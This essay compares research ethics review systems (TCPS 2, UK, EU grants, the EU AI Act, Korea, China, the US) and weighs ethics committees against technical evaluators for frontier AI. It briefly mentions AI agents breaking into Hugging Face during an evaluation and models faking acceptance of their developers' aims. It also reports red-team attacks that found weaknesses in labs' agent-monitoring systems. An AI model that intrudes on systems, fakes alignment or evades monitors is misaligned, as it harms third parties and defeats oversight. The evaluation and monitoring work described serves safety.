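Canadian research ethics boards follow the *Tri-Council Policy Statement* (TCPS 2), the official policy of the country's three federal research agencies. Universities must comply with it to receive funding from the agencies, but a company that doesn't need that funding has no such obligation.

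The current edition of the policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)* (2022), requires a research ethics board to approve research on living human participants, or on human biological materials, before it begins. Participants are people whose data or responses help to answer the research question. They include an engineer whose performance the researcher measures, but not one who only tells the researcher how a company stores its records. A training run without participants is outside the policy, much as it is outside the Common Rule.

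Canada is stricter about studies that do involve people. Minimal-risk research still needs REB review, although it can usually go through a lighter process than a full board meeting. The policy's exemptions cover public information, observation in public places and anonymous data. None of them matches the American exemption for harmless behavioural experiments, so the desk-based uplift study would go to an REB. If an exemption is in doubt, the board makes the final decision.

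Canada's rules on data are similar to the American ones. Researchers may use online material without review if anyone can see it and the people in it have no reasonable expectation of privacy. They need review to use identifiable information from an online group with restricted membership, or to combine anonymous data sets in a way that could reveal who someone is. The rule on combining data matters for AI because developers often do this. A Canadian university that trained a model on linked health and location records might well need review by its research ethics board. The board would be reviewing privacy, though, and could approve the use of the data without learning much about the finished model.

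When an REB reviews a project, it can consider a wider range of harms than an IRB can. The Panel on Research Ethics describes risk as the seriousness and probability of harm "whether to participants or to third parties". The policy's chapter on scope does not exclude long-range effects. It gives the example of a study of sexually transmitted infections in one neighbourhood, which could stigmatise residents who never took part. An REB could reasonably ask whether publishing the results of an uplift study would help an attacker.

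How far an REB may go is less certain. The same chapter defines harm as a negative effect on participants' welfare, and it discusses probability in terms of participants too. The non-participants it considers are mostly communities with some connection to the study. This covers a neighbour who suffers stigma more easily than a stranger in another country who falls victim to a cyberattack two years later. The chapter also notes that it may be impossible to estimate how likely a harm is in new fields with no comparable earlier studies, which applies to frontier AI at least as much as to medicine.

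REBs have the authority to refuse a project and to decide how often to review it later, and researchers must report new risks promptly. The Panel on Research Ethics' *REB Review* states that a board may terminate its approval if a researcher fails to submit a status report on time. A new edition of Canada's national standard for these boards sets requirements for their authority, independence and resources, according to Lexpert's *National standard aims to fortify framework for ethical review and oversight*.

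The boards are less sure what to do about AI. Cappello and colleagues surveyed REB chairs, their deputies and ethics office managers at Canadian public universities about how they apply TCPS 2 to AI research. They found that respondents were struggling to interpret the policy, and that a lack of guidance was probably making matters worse. The respondents apply the policy every week, so their confusion deserves more weight than an outsider's complaint. In May 2026, the latest guidance listed by the Panel on Research Ethics was about research during public emergencies.

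### British universities and EU-funded research

In Britain, university committees review most of the academic research involving people that the health service's committees don't. No general law requires universities to have these committees. Universities set them up under their own policies, partly because public funders expect ethics review and a national agreement on research integrity commits universities to high ethical standards.

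British university ethics committees usually review work with human participants or personal data. Some also ask about environmental damage or misuse of results, so the questions a computer scientist faces can depend on the university. The Economic and Social Research Council, the country's main public funder of social science, says research should aim to maximise benefits to individuals and society and minimise harm. A committee could use this principle to raise wider dangers, but the committee has no authority over a company's private research unless the university is involved.

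EU research funding rules are closer to China's broad approach. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, applicants must assess the foreseeable ethical issues in their project's aims, methods and likely impact. Ethics experts screen proposals before the European Commission signs a grant, and assess the most serious or complex cases more fully. The Commission can impose conditions, order checks during the project, and reject or end a project that is ethically unacceptable.

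The ethics questionnaire in EU grant applications has a section on AI. Applicants must say whether their system could discriminate against people or influence human decisions. They must also consider harm to society or the environment, including harm from plausible uses other than the intended one. A separate security section covers misuse of the results. China's final 2026 rules mention only a system's expected use, so EU grant applicants face a tougher question about unintended uses than Chinese developers do.

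The weakness of this system is that it works through grants, which the companies that train frontier models are the least likely to need.

### Research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies whether or not they take public money, but it has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

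A university that trains a model only for its own experiments can rely on the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act. That exemption does not cover a company that intends to sell its model, but the company can rely on Article 2(8) for much of its early work. The Act does not require either of them to seek approval from an ethics committee, but it leaves in place any ethics review that other EU or national laws require, such as review of a clinical trial.

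The exemptions are narrower for the largest models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, these duties apply throughout the model's life, starting with its main training run.

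Those duties are hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release. The most natural reading is that a company preparing a model for the European market must manage its risks during development, while a model that will never reach the market may fall outside the Act. The Act's introductory text supports this reading. It suggests that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could still use a very capable model internally for its AI research.

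### South Korea's voluntary committees

South Korea's framework law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is the closest foreign counterpart to China's system, at least in name. Article 28 provides for AI ethics committees inside organisations. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists educational institutions, research institutions and AI businesses among those that may create them. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) describes the law as encouraging such committees.

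No organisation in Korea has to have an AI committee. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide, confirms that Korean law does not generally require companies to create a dedicated one. An amended version of the law from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) keeps these committees and calls them "self-regulatory".

A committee can check whether its organisation follows national ethical principles, investigate human rights concerns and train staff, according to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critical analysis from an American technology think tank. These tasks are useful, but none gives the committee legal power to refuse a training run. In healthcare, they also overlap with those of the IRBs that Korea already requires for research on people.

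The Korean government announced its AI ethics principles on 24 August 2026. They consist of three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven guidelines, including privacy. Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) considered them closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government plans to add case-based guidance and self-assessment checklists for each sector. For now, both the principles and the ethics committees that check compliance with them are voluntary.

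Korea's binding duties depend on computing power. Article 32 requires companies with models above a set threshold to plan for risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the ministry. The draft decree put the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's figure. ITIF objects that computing power is a poor guide to danger, since a small amount of further training can greatly increase a model's impact. It would prefer the government's AI safety institute to test models after release. The objection is reasonable, but testing only after release would miss the risks of internal use, which a plan covering the model's whole life could at least address.

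The ministry can demand data, inspect companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Fines apply to only three violations, one of which is ignoring a corrective order. A company that failed to submit its risk plan would apparently be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to fix the problem.

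### One project in four systems

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model that it expects to be better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. It will pay for the work itself, recruit no volunteers, and train the model on public text and code. It will then test the model as an agent by giving it tools to look for flaws in copies of real programs on the company's own network. If the results are good, the company will sell access to the model.

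In China, the project leader would have to decide whether the model might endanger public order or another protected interest. A model that could help criminals disable a hospital or a bank would surely meet that test, so the leader should apply to the company's ethics committee or a service center for review before training begins. The reviewers would ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether users can control the agent and whether the company has an emergency plan. They could refuse the project, or suspend or end it later. Experts would re-examine the case only if the committee decided that the agent belonged on the high-risk list.

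Article 18 of China's 2026 AI Measures, in the translation by Geopolitechs, allows organisations working on a joint project to recognise one another's ethics reviews. This avoids duplicate work when both committees are competent. It could also let a project rely on the more lenient committee, because the article doesn't say which partner's committee should take the lead.

In the United States, the same project would not need IRB approval because it has no human subjects and no federal support. State laws on frontier developers might require the company to report on the model's risks, but they would not require an ethics committee's approval. The company's leaders would decide whether to continue. If the agent attacked someone else's computers, prosecutors or the victim might take legal action afterwards.

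Suppose the company asks an American university to compare the agent with 40 professional security testers, and the university has a federal grant for the work. The testers are human subjects, so the university must consider the Common Rule. The study might be exempt. If it isn't, the IRB would examine the testers' consent, their privacy and any risk to their careers. The board could stop the comparison, but the company could keep training and testing the model without the university.

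A Canadian REB wouldn't see the company's original project either. It would have to review the comparison with professional testers, even if the risk to them was minimal. It could ask whether the published results might help attackers and require the researchers to leave out details of unfixed flaws. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could refuse to approve the university's part of the work, but like the IRB, it would have no authority over the model.

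In the European Union, no ethics committee would review the project as the company planned it. If the training exceeded the AI Act's threshold, the company would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks, which under the EU's code of practice include help with cyberattacks. The Commission would judge whether the company had identified and controlled those risks. It could demand information, evaluate the model, require safeguards, restrict the model's sale or order the company to withdraw it from the market. These powers are greater than any IRB's, but they are strongest over a model that is on sale or about to be.

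Finding flaws in copies of programs on a private network is ordinary development work, so Article 2(8) would probably exempt it. If the company tested the agent on live systems outside its laboratory, it could lose that exemption. It would not automatically need permission for the test, because the Act's approval procedure for real-world testing is for listed high-risk uses, and finding software flaws isn't obviously one of them. An EU grant would make a bigger difference, because independent experts would ask about misuse before the project began and the Commission could refuse the money.

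Only the Chinese rules would require an ethics committee to approve this project before training starts. The table compares them with the other systems.

| System | Legal basis | Scope | Reviewers | Second review | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures | AI research and development that may pose listed ethical risks, with or without participants | The organisation's committee or a service center | Government-organised experts for listed projects, with exemptions | Refusal, suspension or termination; penalties under other laws |
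| United States | Common Rule; separate rules for clinical tests of drugs and devices | Research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates | IRB | Optional review by the institution, which may reject an approved study | Refusal, suspension or termination of approval; loss of federal support |
| Canada | TCPS 2, a condition of federal research funding | Research on living participants or human biological materials | REB | Reconsideration or appeal at the researcher's request | Refusal or termination of approval; possible loss of funding |
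| British universities | University policies and funders' conditions | Usually research with participants or personal data; sometimes wider | University committee | Depends on the university | Refusal; university discipline; possible loss of funding |
| EU-funded research | Horizon Europe regulation and grant agreement | Projects that apply for EU money, including AI projects without participants | Ethics experts working for the Commission | Fuller assessment of serious or complex cases | Conditions on the grant; rejection or termination |
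| EU AI Act | EU regulation | General-purpose models for the EU market, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | The company, under the Commission's supervision; no ethics committee | The Commission may evaluate the model | Restriction or withdrawal from the market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Framework law on AI | Voluntary committees for any AI organisation; compulsory risk plans above a computing threshold | The organisation's committee, if it has one; the ministry receives risk plans | None required for committee decisions | None for lacking a committee; fines of up to 30 million won for certain other violations |

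## The case for extending ethics committees to frontier AI

Outside China, a company can usually train a frontier model without asking an ethics committee. People who want to extend ethics review to frontier AI rely on four premises: review is most useful before a project begins; judging risk is partly a matter of values, so engineers shouldn't do it alone; institutions already know how to run committees; and approval can be made a condition of funding or a legal requirement.

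Supporters of ethics review have different aims. China's industry ministry, in its questions and answers on the 2026 AI Measures, presents review as a way to prevent harms such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes while the industry keeps growing. A group of Stanford academics wants researchers to consider how their work could affect society before they receive a grant. Some critics of military AI want committees that can veto the use of research for weapons and surveillance. Of these three, only the ministry can impose review on a company, and none is concerned mainly with frontier models.

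### The four premises

The simplest argument is that ethics committees can step in early. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, say that researchers should consider harm to society before they settle on their data, models and methods of evaluation. A change made a year later could mean discarding the work instead of rewriting a plan. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, admire IRBs because they can block a study before anyone has spent much on it. The argument is stronger for frontier models because training runs are so expensive.

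Suppose a model helps both hospital staff and criminals find the same flaws in the hospital's software. Specialists can measure both effects, but deciding how much risk patients should bear so that other people can have a better model is a value judgment. The philosopher Debra Satz, one of the Stanford group, argues in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that such problems need people from many fields working together. She also criticizes ethicists who pronounce on technology from a distance. Sahoo and colleagues go further and want people exposed to the harm, such as communities under surveillance, to have votes equal to the technical experts'.

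Some evidence suggests that scientists overlook wider harms when left to themselves. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list their projects' risks in grant applications. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. The applicants who thought harder about large effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

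In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) argue that universities can widen the remit of their existing ethics committees without waiting for a new system. They focus on the environmental harm from heavy computing, including AI. They looked for the research ethics policies of 24 leading British universities and found 22, of which 13 mentioned the environment. The policies rarely made clear how much environmental harm would bring a project before a committee, so researchers could easily conclude that the rule did not apply to them. The same would happen with frontier AI unless the rules specified which projects they covered. China's industry ministry also built on an existing system when it adapted the general procedure of the 2023 Measures to AI, but finding committee members who understand the technology is much harder than copying a procedure.

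The last premise is that researchers can be made to undergo ethics review. European research funders already do this. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, the EU's previous research programme applied ethics review to every proposal it considered for funding. A company that pays for its own research needs a different incentive. China requires review by law. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make some other scarce resource, such as permission to hire, conditional on review. For a frontier developer, the obvious choice would be computing power, because no large training run can happen without it.

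### Stanford's experiment with grants

The best-documented attempt to put these ideas into practice is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020. Its founders wanted it to cover the harms to society that American IRBs leave out. They persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research, to withhold each project's grant until the project had completed a review.

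Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what the team will do about them. HAI sends the ESR only the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panel members read each one, including someone who knows the broad field and someone with a different perspective. They score their concern from one to five, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. The panel then clears a project or asks the researchers to respond, which takes one to two weeks according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. It can recommend that HAI refuse funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

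In its first year the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%), three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. The panel still saw risks in them but was satisfied with the plans to reduce those risks. At least one member had wanted to veto several projects.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 seed proposals. The table gives the most common ones.

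| Issue | Proposals in which researchers raised it | Proposals in which the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that an IRB should handle, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving a wider range of people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel identified at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 projects, so it did more than check what applicants had written. It was more lenient about dual use. One team planned to train models on remote sensing data for environmental work. The team recognised that an authoritarian state might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had better data. The panel answered that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but cleared the project without requiring a reply. Another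 team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After several exchanges, the team promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper, and the panel accepted that. These may have been sensible decisions about small academic projects, but a promise to write about safeguards would be inadequate for a model that could attack a hospital.

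Researchers liked the process more than its founders had expected. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and heard back from 23 projects (66%). Every respondent was willing to submit to the ESR again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the evaluation published in the journal PNAS, gives 95% confidence intervals of 87% to 100% for willingness to return and 37% to 77% for influence on design. The second interval is wide because the sample was small. Among respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% reported an influence. Of those whose proposals went straight through, 37% said they would go through the process again only if they had to.

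In interviews, 16 researchers described whether and how the review had influenced their work. Four named a specific change they had made, and one of those teams was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect later decisions. Five saw no effect on their design. The last said the advice might have made a difference if the team hadn't already collected its data, which supports the argument for early review.

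The answers are good evidence that the review made some researchers think again, and that tying a requirement to funding need not provoke strong opposition, but they aren't evidence that the research became safer. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand or compared them with a similar group that had no review. Some had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of the ESR, and some may have been polite about it because colleagues ran it. Even if a project's design changed, the change might have had no effect on the harm that worried the panel.

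The later record is larger but contains less information about results. Stanford HAI (2024), in a submission to the US National Science Foundation, reported that over five years the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers. Bias was a risk in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. If a project's risks still outweigh its benefits after discussion, the panel tells the funder, but the submission gives no figure for how often this has happened.

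One case in that submission resembles the misuse risks of frontier models. Researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While completing the ESR statement, they realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor its use, and the panel urged them to do more. The team then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for help. The panel started work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. Answering a few questions on a form early on led these experts to notice a serious danger in their own work, though it helped that they wanted to find it.

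A company's training run would be a harder test of this kind of review than Stanford's grant applications. Stanford's applicants needed the grant but could look for money elsewhere, and Bernstein and colleagues cite that alternative to answer the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom. A frontier company has its own money, but it could lose its lead over competitors if the panel refused a project. The company would also have to show the panel commercial secrets. Most importantly, the Stanford projects usually had a stated purpose, such as tutoring or diagnosis. Stanford HAI finds it more useful to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it than in isolation, but a general-purpose model has thousands of possible settings.

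The number of reviews would be less of a problem at an AI company. The bioethicist David Magnus, another founder of the ESR, considers scale its biggest challenge, because reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40. A company starts far fewer large training runs than that, though a committee would need much longer to review each one.

### Ethics flags at AI conferences

AI conferences try to influence research later, when the authors want to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require each paper to include a statement on its wider impact. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that the conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic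 data. These decisions were tougher than the ESR's in its first year, but the authors had already finished the research and could submit it elsewhere.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to papers flagged for ethics concerns after they are rejected or withdrawn from a conference. The team chose the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because it publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers, compared the likely matches by hand, and identified 446 that they were confident were resubmissions.

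They then checked whether the authors had changed the part of the research that caused the concern.

| Change after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |

83% of authors left the problem alone or mainly changed how they wrote about it, and 17% changed what they did. The useful changes included running safety evaluations, removing details that identified people, and getting IRB review. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so there was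 a fair chance that reviewers at the next conference would miss it.

The study could understate the effect of flags. It leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have fixed the problem to get in, and it can't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Some flags were probably mistaken or concerned things the authors were already doing properly. But some of the 17% may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Only three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview agreed, and results may differ at other conferences.

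Still, 83% is high, and it is consistent with the authors' incentives. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and want conferences to consider an ethics review before the research is done. Supporters of committees can fairly cite the figure as evidence against leaving review until the end. It doesn't show that early review would work, because a company could drop its promises just as easily after winning approval if nobody checks.

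### Committees with a veto

Sahoo and colleagues argue that AI researchers already produce plenty of ethics statements and risk assessments, but that nobody who reads them has the authority to stop a harmful use. Institutions that restrain themselves also lose money and influence to those that don't. They propose a committee that can forbid an institution to hand over or deploy a technology when there is a credible risk of, for example, military use or surveillance of a marginalised group. The grounds for a veto would be narrow and set in advance. Researchers could appeal, and the institution couldn't punish people for objecting. Funders could require such committees as a condition of grants, as they already require IRBs.

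An appendix to the proposal includes a mathematical model of why ethics fails without a veto. The model divides responsibility equally among *n* people or organisations in a chain and assumes that each one after the first cooperates with probability *α*. The enforceable share of responsibility is then *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, or about 13% with the default values of six actors and a probability of 0.95. The formula illustrates a reasonable worry about long chains of responsibility, but it is not evidence that a veto would work, because the model assumes that a veto raises the share to 100%.

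The proposal by Sahoo and colleagues also covers less than many people want for frontier AI, because the veto would apply to transfer and deployment but not to inquiry. Anyone who wants a committee to refuse a training run would also have to argue that developing or testing a model can be dangerous in itself. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, is good evidence that it can be.

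Others have proposed a veto inside companies. A commentary in Fortune (2022), using banks as its model, proposed that a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, chair an AI committee and sign off every project. The committee could block any project. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats binding decisions as one option among several. A company also has to decide the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources, and a veto is of little use if the board has no staff to investigate the projects it votes on.

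In the Stanford survey, no researcher moderately or strongly disagreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Eleven interviewees agreed to some extent, though five of them wanted the panel to try hard to improve a project first. Engineers had more doubts. One said that a worrying outcome can make a subject more important to study, which is often true of dangerous capabilities in AI. A medical researcher asked why a panel should have the power to refuse if it would suffer no consequences after approving something harmful. Anyone designing a committee for frontier AI should be able to answer that question.

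### Does review become form-filling?

Many researchers would say that all this leads to paperwork. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, observe that some people already see ethics review as a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before the real work. One Stanford interviewee said the last round of questions felt like "busy work" because the answers weren't going to change the research. Paperwork can also do harm. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a weak impact statement may give researchers and readers a false sense of security. Sahoo and colleagues call it "laundering" when an institution documents that it considered a danger and treats the document as a substitute for acting on it.

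The objection is right about a lot of existing review, in which applicants can satisfy a committee with general assurances, but a committee can require concrete commitments. The ESR's first applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the founders began to require specific steps to reduce it. For a frontier model, anyone can copy "we will test for biological risks" from the last application. A committee could instead insist that the plan name the test, the people who will run it and the result that would halt training. The committee could then check whether the company had followed the plan.

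Ethics review needs follow-up after the initial decision. Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research after it is done as well as before, and the ESR's founders have worked on annual updates from researchers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that AI companies publish how many decisions someone challenged, how many changed as a result and how many projects stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative. A committee that approved 50 projects without altering one would need to explain why, although a company could inflate the number of changes by deliberately submitting plans with easily corrected mistakes.

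None of this helps if the members can't understand the test results.

### Specialists measure, the committee decides

The obvious remedy is to let technical specialists do the measuring and leave the decision to the committee. Ordinary committees can already consult outside experts, but for frontier AI the specialists would need to test the model themselves as well as comment on an application, perhaps as evaluators embedded in the company with access similar to that of its staff.

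*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a detailed version for a hypothetical single national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Congress has given the project's board the legal power to permit or forbid what the project does. The board sets "tripwire" capabilities in advance, and if a model reaches one, work stops until the risk is under control. Any worried staff member can also trigger a short pause, but longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that going ahead wouldn't create an intolerable risk. The board makes reversible decisions by simple majority and more consequential ones by a larger majority.

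That board is civilian-led but consists of technical experts, so it wouldn't satisfy people who think risk is partly a question of values. A mixed committee could use the same procedure. Suppose a company plans a model that will be good at biology. Before training, the committee approves the tests and the results that would require a halt. Specialists from outside the project team then test the model and find that it gives beginners real help with a dangerous procedure but also saves vaccine researchers months of work. They report how sure they are and what they couldn't test. The committee might allow vetted laboratories to use the model, refuse a public launch, and require a new decision if further training improves the model's biology. Publishing the weights would need the larger majority, since nobody can undo it.

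This arrangement keeps the attractive parts of the original case. The committee is involved before the money is spent, people other than engineers judge which risks are worth taking, and approval depends on something harder to fake than a statement. It also gives the evaluators a committee to report their findings to. Rosenbacke and colleagues complain that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups with nothing to connect them, so outside evaluators can warn a company but can't stop it.

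China already has ethics committees with mixed membership that can reject a project. China Daily reports that the 2026 AI Measures also call for better tools for risk assessment and auditing, and for high-quality public datasets to support ethics review. The industry ministry wants service providers to offer testing, risk monitoring and certification, with particular help for small companies. Requiring committees to see the results of dangerous-capability tests before they vote would be a modest addition to the written rules, and would probably do more for frontier safety than another general principle.

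Rosenbacke and colleagues would still object to leaving the decision to a committee, because committee members tend not to feel individually responsible for what the group decides. They want a named person to be responsible for each decision, and they want a record, written beforehand, of who supplied the evidence and who challenged it. A committee could meet most of these demands by recording each member's vote and having the chair sign the decision. Members who approved a model against the specialists' advice would have to give their reasons in writing, and people could hold them accountable for those reasons if the model later did harm.

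## The case for technical evaluators and regulators instead

If specialists have to measure a frontier model before a committee can vote on it, doing without the committee may be simpler. Companies would set limits on dangerous capabilities in advance, specialists would test models against those limits, and regulators would act against companies that broke the rules. The largest developers already do some of this voluntarily, and several governments have begun to require parts of it.

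### What critics hold against committees

The most obvious problem with review committees is their lack of expertise. *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*, a 1998 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that IRBs reviewed too much research, too quickly and with too little expertise. Those boards mostly judged medical studies, which many of their members knew something about, and frontier models are harder to judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise as the first thing an evaluator needs, including an understanding of how tests go wrong. For example, a model may act as if it has accepted the aims its developers are training it to have when it has not.

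A review from May 2026 illustrates the work involved. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A panel of volunteers that trusted the survey would have reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, and could make the same mistake with a more dangerous model.

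Supporters of committees can reply that a committee could hire METR to do this check. *Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen et al., 2021) discusses the difficulties IRBs have with medical AI and recommends adapting the boards. That is reasonable as long as the members accept that they depend on the specialists for the technical part.

The inspector general also warned that conflicts of interest threatened the boards' independence. A hospital's board consists largely of people who work for the hospital, which wants the money and prestige that research brings. A frontier company's committee would be under even more commercial pressure. Outside members help, and so does a second panel the company doesn't choose, as in China's expert re-examination. But a company that picks and pays its own reviewers will always have some influence over them, whether they are philosophers or engineers.

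A third complaint is that committees approve individual projects, while model development is continuous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, was criticising outside testers who arrive shortly before a release. The criticism applies equally to a committee that approves a training plan and returns a year later. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

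METR has therefore tried assessing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. METR looked at the risk from AI agents that the companies were using themselves, whether or not a product launch was planned. A committee could follow a company this closely only if its members worked at it full time, and they would then be doing much the same job as the evaluators.

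### The cost of wider review

The other complaint comes from researchers who have worked under IRBs. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that American officials designed ethics rules for medical and psychological experiments, then extended them to the social sciences without much evidence that interviews and surveys were doing harm. The legal scholar Carl Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the whole system does more harm than good because it delays useful research and gives boards wide discretion with little accountability.

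The best-known example is a checklist that intensive care units in Michigan used to prevent infections from catheters. It had five simple steps, including washing hands and cleaning skin, and the infection rate fell by about two thirds. Nobody had suggested that these steps were dangerous to patients, but in 2007 the federal office that oversees IRBs decided that the project was research and should have had a board's review, so the hospitals stopped collecting data. The office changed its position early in 2008, after public criticism.

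If an ethics committee had to consider every possible misuse of every AI model, a student training a small model to sort photographs of birds might wait weeks for permission. The committee would also have less time for the few projects that could do serious damage.

This is a good objection to a vague rule, but a legislature can write a narrow one. The US government eventually narrowed the Common Rule, which has excluded oral history and journalism from its definition of research since 2018. Frontier AI is easier to separate from ordinary work than most subjects are, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs. A rule that applied only above a high computing threshold would not cover the student. It would also miss some dangerous smaller models. China avoids that problem by defining scope by type of ethical risk, but its approach covers far more projects.

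### From threshold to outside check

The main alternative to committee approval is a company safety framework based on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises to take extra precautions. METR described the basic idea in September 2023, and its list of published policies in February 2025 included those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The details differ, but a typical framework works like this:

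1. The company identifies an ability that would be dangerous and sets a threshold for it. A common one is giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. It runs capability evaluations during and after training, and its testers try to draw out the model's best performance.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards before it goes further. It might block dangerous requests, restrict who can use the model and protect the weights better against theft.
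4. Outsiders check the result. They may read the company's evidence, run their own tests or try to defeat the safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. It released the model with filters for dangerous requests and stronger security for the weights. Anthropic was right to add these protections without waiting for proof that the model could give that much help.

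Outside checks began as short tests before a launch. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and those for GPT-5 included hacking, deception and planning for laboratory work. The outside tests supplement the company's own evaluations.

Some checks now go deeper. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found weaknesses. It is hard to imagine an ordinary ethics committee doing this, even with a very good specialist referee.

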